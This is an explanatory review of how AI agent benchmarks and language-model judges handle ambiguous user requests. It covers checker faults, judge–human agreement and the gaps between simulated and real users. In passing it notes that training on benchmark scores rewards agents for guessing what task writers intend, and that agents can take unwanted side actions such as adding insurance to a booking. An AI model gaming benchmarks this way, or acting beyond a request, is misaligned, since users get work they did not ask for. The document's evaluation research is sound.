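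Miyai and colleagues quote a similar case from WebArena: "Buy the highest rated product from the category within a budget under $20." An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and was marked as failing. The reference answer was that the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products to check. Most shoppers would consider the agent's choice a success, because a rating can't exceed 100%. The reference answer makes sense if the user insists on proof that no other product is rated higher. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the $20 includes delivery, much as the Lisbon task left tax unclear.

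A task in WebArena-Lite asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and moved to Delaware as a child, and several American towns are called Bridgeport. Gan and colleagues discuss an agent's run on this task because it found a time of about three hours and 24 minutes but couldn't submit it in a valid format. They don't ask which hometown the user meant. A checker with a single reference time would fix one interpretation of the task without anyone noticing that there were others.

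The audits therefore divide the blame in different ways:

| Audit | Faults found | Instruction, reference answer or environment | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyai and colleagues, WebArena | 134 tasks | 75 (56%), including ambiguous instructions | 59 (44%) |
| Andreux and colleagues, WebArena | 71 tasks | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
| ServiceNow, WebArena | No total given | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
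| Gan and colleagues, WebArena-Lite | 47 runs | None, because the rules for corrections covered only checker faults | 47 (100%) |
| Dong and colleagues, five benchmarks | 23 runs | 7 (30%), all broken tasks | 16 (70%) |
| Cui and colleagues, OSWorld-Verified | 34 runs | Some ambiguous instructions, not counted | The rest, not counted |

None of these audits gives a separate figure for ambiguous instructions. The closest is the 75 annotation errors, which also include other kinds of mistakes. The true number could still be larger than the audits suggest, because a reviewer who shares the authors' reading of an instruction will count other reasonable interpretations as genuine failures.

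*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the problem, though through the agent's failures. The study ran GPT-4o on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, such as exchanging a delivered order, and analysed the 39 that failed. For each failure, annotators identified the first mistake from which the agent never recovered. The cause they assigned most often, in 13 of the 39 failures (33.3%), was underspecified user intent, meaning that the agent lacked information it needed at that point.

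Those 13 failures aren't necessarily the benchmark's fault. τ-bench includes a simulated user, so in some cases the agent may have failed to ask for the missing information. Such failures can also be hard for a judge to detect. Barke and colleagues built an automatic judge that derives rules from the tools, the shop's policy and the record of the run, then looks for violations. With this evidence, it became much better at recognising some kinds of failure, such as a misread tool result. But it never correctly identified underspecified intent, perhaps because missing information often leaves no trace in the record.

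### What does an unclear goal reward?

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have two equally plausible readings, and the checker accepts only one reading of each. An agent that handles the other 90 perfectly will score about 95 if it picks readings at random, and 90 if it stops to ask about the ambiguous tasks and nobody answers. It could score 100 if it has learned from similar tasks which readings the task writers usually intend.

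The ranking is misleading for anyone choosing a booking agent. The agent that asked comes last, though it might serve real users best. The top-ranked agent has learned what the benchmark authors usually mean, but the Lisbon user may mean something else. Training an agent on these scores would encourage it to guess, which could be one reason agents so rarely ask.

Ambiguity affects scores more as agents improve. An agent that fails 70 of the 100 tasks because it can't use the website loses few points to ambiguity, while an agent that can do everything else fails only on the ten ambiguous tasks.

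### Can better instructions solve the problem?

WebArena Verified removes language models from the scoring and uses fixed rules instead. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two changes that make this possible.

One fix is to state the output format in the instruction. A task about shop orders, for example, now asks for a list in which each entry has a "month" field and a "count" field. The checker also converts common data types to a standard form, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. An agent that finds the right numbers should no longer fail because of how it wrote them.

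The task asks for the monthly count of "successful" orders, but the format doesn't settle whether that means orders that customers paid for, orders that the shop delivered, or orders that nobody returned. The shop's own labels may show which is meant. If they don't, the agent has to guess which meaning the exact check of the count is based on.

The other change is to rewrite instructions that are too open for an exact check. One original task read, "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." The new version reads, "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product." Two people who follow the new instruction should produce the same list, which a program can check.

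But the new task has a different goal. A four-star review may contain the most useful criticism, for example that a jacket runs small, while a one-star review may be titled just "Terrible". Someone deciding whether to buy the jacket would probably prefer an answer to the original question. The rewritten task removes the need for an agent to decide which complaints are the main ones, and for a judge to decide whether the agent chose well.

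This is often a good trade for a benchmark. Fixed rules give the same run the same verdict every time, and ServiceNow can score old runs again from a record of the browser's network traffic. Researchers comparing two agents then know that a difference in score didn't come from inconsistent judging.

WebArena Verified still tests one kind of interpretation. The agent has to state whether it was retrieving information, changing something or only navigating to a page, so an agent that edits a document it was asked to review would fail. It must also report how the task ended, such as success, item not found or permission denied, but no status is specific to ambiguous instructions. An agent that noticed that "successful" was ambiguous would have to pick a reading or report some other error.

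Miyai and colleagues made the same tradeoff in WebChoreArena. They acknowledge that agents need to handle ambiguous instructions, but they prioritized tasks they could score reliably. Ten annotators spent more than 300 hours producing 532 tasks. They checked each other's work in groups, yet many ambiguities became apparent only when agents attempted the tasks. A judge that reads a request and a plan before the agent acts could miss the same kind of ambiguity.

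A deployed judge can't make this repair on its own. Benchmark designers can decide that "main criticisms" means the titles of low-rated reviews, because they set the task. The Lisbon request belongs to the user, so a judge can draft a precise version but needs the user to confirm it. A high score on WebArena Verified therefore shows that an agent can carry out a clear request, but is weak evidence that it can work out an unclear one.

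RealWebAssist, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues released in 2025, keeps the unclear instructions. Its requests come from real people who used a web assistant for a series of tasks on several websites. Some are ambiguous, and others make sense only given what the person said or did earlier. The agent has to work out what the person meant and then act on the right part of the page. Other benchmarks test this by removing information on purpose, but the gaps in RealWebAssist are ones that people left without being told to.

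Keeping the original wording makes scoring harder because somebody has to decide which action was right for each unclear request. An annotator who misreads the request will produce a wrong label, and someone writing a checker can make the same mistake. The person who made the request is the best one to decide which action was right.

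## Do the judges' verdicts match those of the people who made the request?

Few tests of judges ask the person who made the request. Researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with a benchmark's hidden specification or with the verdicts of outside annotators, who see only the request and what the agent did. These yardsticks can disagree. Suppose the agent finds a cheaper non-refundable room in Lisbon, at 440 euros with all charges, and the user is waiting for a visa:

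| Yardstick | Information behind the verdict | Verdict on the 440-euro room |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden specification | What the authors wrote down, such as "450 euros including tax" | Pass |
| Outside annotators | The request and the plan | Probably pass |
| The user | What they meant, and the pending visa | Fail |

A judge that approves this room agrees with the specification and the annotators, but the user would have rejected the room. Agreement with a specification shows that a judge can apply criteria, and agreement with annotators shows that it interprets requests much as other strangers do. Researchers have to ask the users themselves to find out whether a judge can infer what they want.

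### With the criteria in hand

Judges do well when someone gives them the criteria. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade agents on airline bookings and on everyday tasks such as setting reminders. They broke each task into grading notes, short statements such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For each note, the judge read the task summary, the conversation and the agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had done what the note required. It ruled several times, and the majority verdict counted.

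For runs by a GPT-5 agent, the judge agreed with a human rater with a kappa of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.92 on the everyday tasks. For three other agents, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Each figure comes from only 27 to 42 notes. The researchers also counted any verdict the rater found ambiguous as agreement, so the true values are probably a little lower. The iPrefBench judge, which had the user's profile and hidden details, agreed with annotators about as closely.

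These results measure how well a judge applies criteria. Given the note "the total must be under 450 euros including tax", the judge only has to compare the total, 456, with 450, because whoever wrote the note has already decided that the limit includes tax. Applying criteria well is useful if the user has approved them, but it doesn't help a judge that has only the original request.

### What outside annotators can judge

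Annotators who see only the request have to interpret it, as the judge does. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating the same actions. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

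None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision, the share of approved runs that had actually succeeded. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, but about 30% of the runs it approved had failed. The benchmarks' own checkers were more precise, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. Side effects were much harder for the judges to detect. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini warned of one, it was right only about 7% of the time, so it would be unreliable for catching an agent that added travel insurance to the Lisbon booking.

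These models are old, and newer judges agree with annotators more often. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents across 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The best judge in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots, matched the final labels 90.9% of the time.

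These figures don't show that this judge was better than the students. The 88.4% is how often the students agreed with each other, while the 90.9% is how often the judge agreed with the label they settled on. When two students disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them still matches the final label, so an average student would have matched it about 94% of the time.

The simple judge matched or beat the purpose-built ones with most models. Among the better methods, the choice of model mattered more than the design. Rosset and colleagues credited their verifier's advantage to its design, so how much design matters probably depends on which judges are compared.

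The model also affected which mistakes the judges made. Among the runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong, 30 of 48 were false rejections with GPT-5-mini, but 71 of 78 were false approvals with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In 27 of the Qwen cases, the judges overlooked a constraint, such as "nearest" in a request about a parking lot.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with people step by step. The benchmark has 305 desktop tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. The human column shows how well a second person's answers matched the labels.

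| Question about each step | Best judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 82.0 | 95.4 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work but much worse at recognising that something couldn't be done. More reasoning made it less likely to mark a case as infeasible. It marked 9.7% of cases as infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% at the highest setting, while people marked 15.3%. Judging plans depends heavily on recognising what can't be done, because the judge has to predict whether steps will work before the agent has tried them.

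OSWorld-Pro only partly tests whether a judge can interpret a request, because the judge received the list of subgoals, which works much like grading notes. The company that managed the annotators also removed tasks with unclear or underspecified goals before labelling began, and it would probably have removed the Lisbon request.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the user's background. The researchers built 26 phone apps around an invented San Francisco professional, Jordan Avery, and some tasks ask the agent to work out Avery's habits, such as the usual route to work. On 128 runs, the judge agreed with annotators at a kappa of 0.77. But the right answers come from data the researchers planted, and Avery is fictional, so no actual user can correct an answer by explaining, for example, that last month's commute was unusual.

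Annotators can also agree closely with one another, as those who labelled MisActBench did, and still be wrong about an unusual user, such as the one with a cane for whom 800 metres isn't near.

### What happens when the users decide?

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, asked the users themselves. They built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. The user chooses some papers, and the tool infers a profile from them, including what the user knows and how they like to do research. When the user asks a question, the tool proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics. The user decides which of these it should follow, and it then writes the report.

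The study interviewed 21 computer science researchers who already used tools similar to MyScholarQA. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute session and thought aloud while using MyScholarQA. They rated the statements in their profiles, the proposed actions, and how well the reports carried out the actions they had chosen. One participant spent the whole session on the profile. Of the 1,044 judgments, 73% were favourable.

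The researchers then sorted the complaints and found nine common problems. The most frequent complaint about the proposed actions was that they were too narrow and would have cut useful material from the report. Other actions strayed from the question. Some profile statements applied something true of one paper to all of the user's work. None of these problems had shown up in the team's earlier tests with invented users and a language-model judge.

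To test whether better judges could have caught these problems, Balepur and colleagues paired each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked. They chose one of the two for its similar style, so the judges couldn't succeed by style alone. Four judges received the same context as the users, including the papers and actions, along with six examples and a definition of the problem in question, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied.

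No judge did significantly better than a program that always answered "satisfied", which would have been right about two-thirds of the time because there were two liked outputs for every disliked one. Users disliked roughly 280 outputs, spread over many kinds of problem, so the tests could have missed a small advantage. Changing the number of examples made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that another prompt, or a model trained on more of this data, might do better.

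Users rated the proposed actions before the tool wrote the report, so these ratings are particularly relevant to a judge of plans. In an earlier part of the study, a judge that was given an invented user's profile preferred personalised actions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. But when five real users tried an early version, they liked about 60% of the personalised actions and about 60% of the generic ones. The judge may have rewarded actions for matching the profile even when the match didn't help with the question.

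The study concerns research reports, where users care about style and detail as well as hard limits. A judge of booking plans might do better, because it is easier to tell whether a bill is under 450 euros than whether a section is too vague. It would have less of an advantage on questions such as whether a hotel is near enough.

### Are there similar tests for shopping or booking?

No published study appears to have compared judges' verdicts with those of the requesters for shopping or booking. The nearest is *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which examined how agents choose among search results. It compared a language-model judge with two human annotators on 375 shopping results and 375 accommodation results. For accommodation, a language model extracted the requirements from each request, and the judge and annotators then checked whether the result met them. They would not have checked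 any requirement that the user had left out of the request.

Studies in other fields have asked people to judge work they had requested. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of a coding agent to rate its work. About 15,000 people took part in more than 36,000 sessions and rated 1,747 of them. Language models that read the whole session predicted those ratings poorly. Smaller statistical models did better using 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had submitted code near the end. A judge of plans couldn't use most of these features, because they appear only after the agent has started work.

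Users' ratings also differed from benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks. Users who gave ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't, so they may not represent all users.

Outside annotators' ratings can match the user's own less closely than a language model's do. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) compared several kinds of labels for search results with the users' own. A language model's usefulness ratings matched most closely, followed by its relevance ratings, and outside annotators' relevance ratings matched least. If the same is true of bookings, some of the errors researchers attribute to judges are errors by the annotators.

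### Can a satisfied user be wrong?

Users know what they wanted but may not know whether the agent did it. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations for satisfaction. According to the benchmark's checks, the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated satisfactory. The failure rate for the whole sample was 57.3%, so a good rating gave no information about whether the agent had completed the task. One conversation that broke off mid-task still scored 4.6 out of 7.

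Two language-model judges closely matched the panel's ratings, with correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85. A developer who checked a judge only against these ratings would think it was reliable. Another judge was more useful. It could see the goal and the agent's actions, and was told to consider whether the agent had resolved the task. On a larger set of conversations, 20.0% of those it approved were failures, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

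The panel had not made the requests, but people who talk to the agent themselves also disagree with the checks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the benchmark scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it scored as successes.

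Some of these disagreements probably come from mistakes in τ-bench, where earlier audits found errors. But the participants could also have missed agents' mistakes, because they saw a conversation, while the checker compared the final state of a database with the expected one. If an agent confirmed a booking but entered the wrong date, the participant might not notice. The Lisbon user might be happy with the room until the 456-euro charge appeared on their card. A user's verdict is therefore a good standard only if the user has seen the full bill, the dates and the cancellation terms.

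### How realistic are simulated users?

A simulated user usually has the hidden specification. In the Lisbon case, it would have been told from the start that the limit included tax and would say so when asked, but a real user might never have thought about tax.

Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulated users on the same tasks and with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones.

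The conversations suggest that this is because the agent had less to work out when the user was simulated. A simulator might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and the order date, while a person might just ask for help with a return "under Sarah". Very short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People also got annoyed and blamed the agent for its mistakes, while simulators politely tried another approach.

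Making a simulated user more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, and some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A more capable model can also explain itself too well to be realistic. Chong and colleagues told simulated users to act as either experts or confused beginners. When GPT-4.1 played the user, an agent made much slower progress with the beginner, but when GPT-5 played both roles, the difference almost disappeared.

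*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which simulators trained on real conversations lowered assistants' scores and exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with each of four specialised models than with people, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the models' poor grasp of their role.

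Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated runs can give a realistic average success rate despite large errors at individual difficulty levels. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels, defined by whether a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five simulated runs. The agent's average success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with participants in the United States. Across the six levels, however, the two rates differed by an average of about 15 percentage points.

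The agent succeeded in 30.8% of runs with people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain part of the difference on the first group, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task that it sometimes completes.

The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom simulated and real success differed by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a gap that a developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed.

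Even the human participants in these studies were acting out tasks that someone else had written, so the comparisons only show how people express a goal they have been given, not what happens when the goal is their own and partly unformed, as it often is when someone books a trip.

### The missing test

A direct test of a plan judge would start with people who are about to book something for themselves. It could run as follows:

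1. Each person writes a request in their own words, then privately records what they want and what would make them turn a booking down. The request has to come first, because thinking about cancellation might prompt them to mention it.
2. An agent proposes a plan. The judge rules on it before execution, using the request and the context it would have in real use. Outside annotators rule on the same material.
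3. The agent carries out every plan, including the ones the judge rejected, and the researchers pay for any unwanted bookings. If only approved plans went ahead, the users could never judge the outcome of the rejected ones.
4. The users see the full bill and the terms, and decide whether the plan served their goal. They don't see the judge's verdict first.

The last condition matters because a verdict can influence the person who reads it. For example, the outside annotators on CUAVerifierBench agreed with the verifier more after reading its reasons.

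The private record would help explain the disagreements. If a user wrote "must be refundable" and the judge approved a non-refundable room, the judge missed a requirement that the user already had. If the user wrote nothing about refunds and objected only after seeing the terms, even a judge that understood their intentions perfectly might not have predicted the objection.

Such a study would need many bookings. Suppose it covered 100 plans, 20 of them bad, and the judge approved four of the bad ones. The measured rate of false approvals would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. With 500 plans and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%.

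The annotators' verdicts would show how much of the judge's error a better model could remove. If careful annotators who didn't know the users predicted their decisions much better than the judge did, the request contained clues that the judge had missed. If they did no better, the missing information probably wasn't in the request, and the judge would need more context or an answer from the user.
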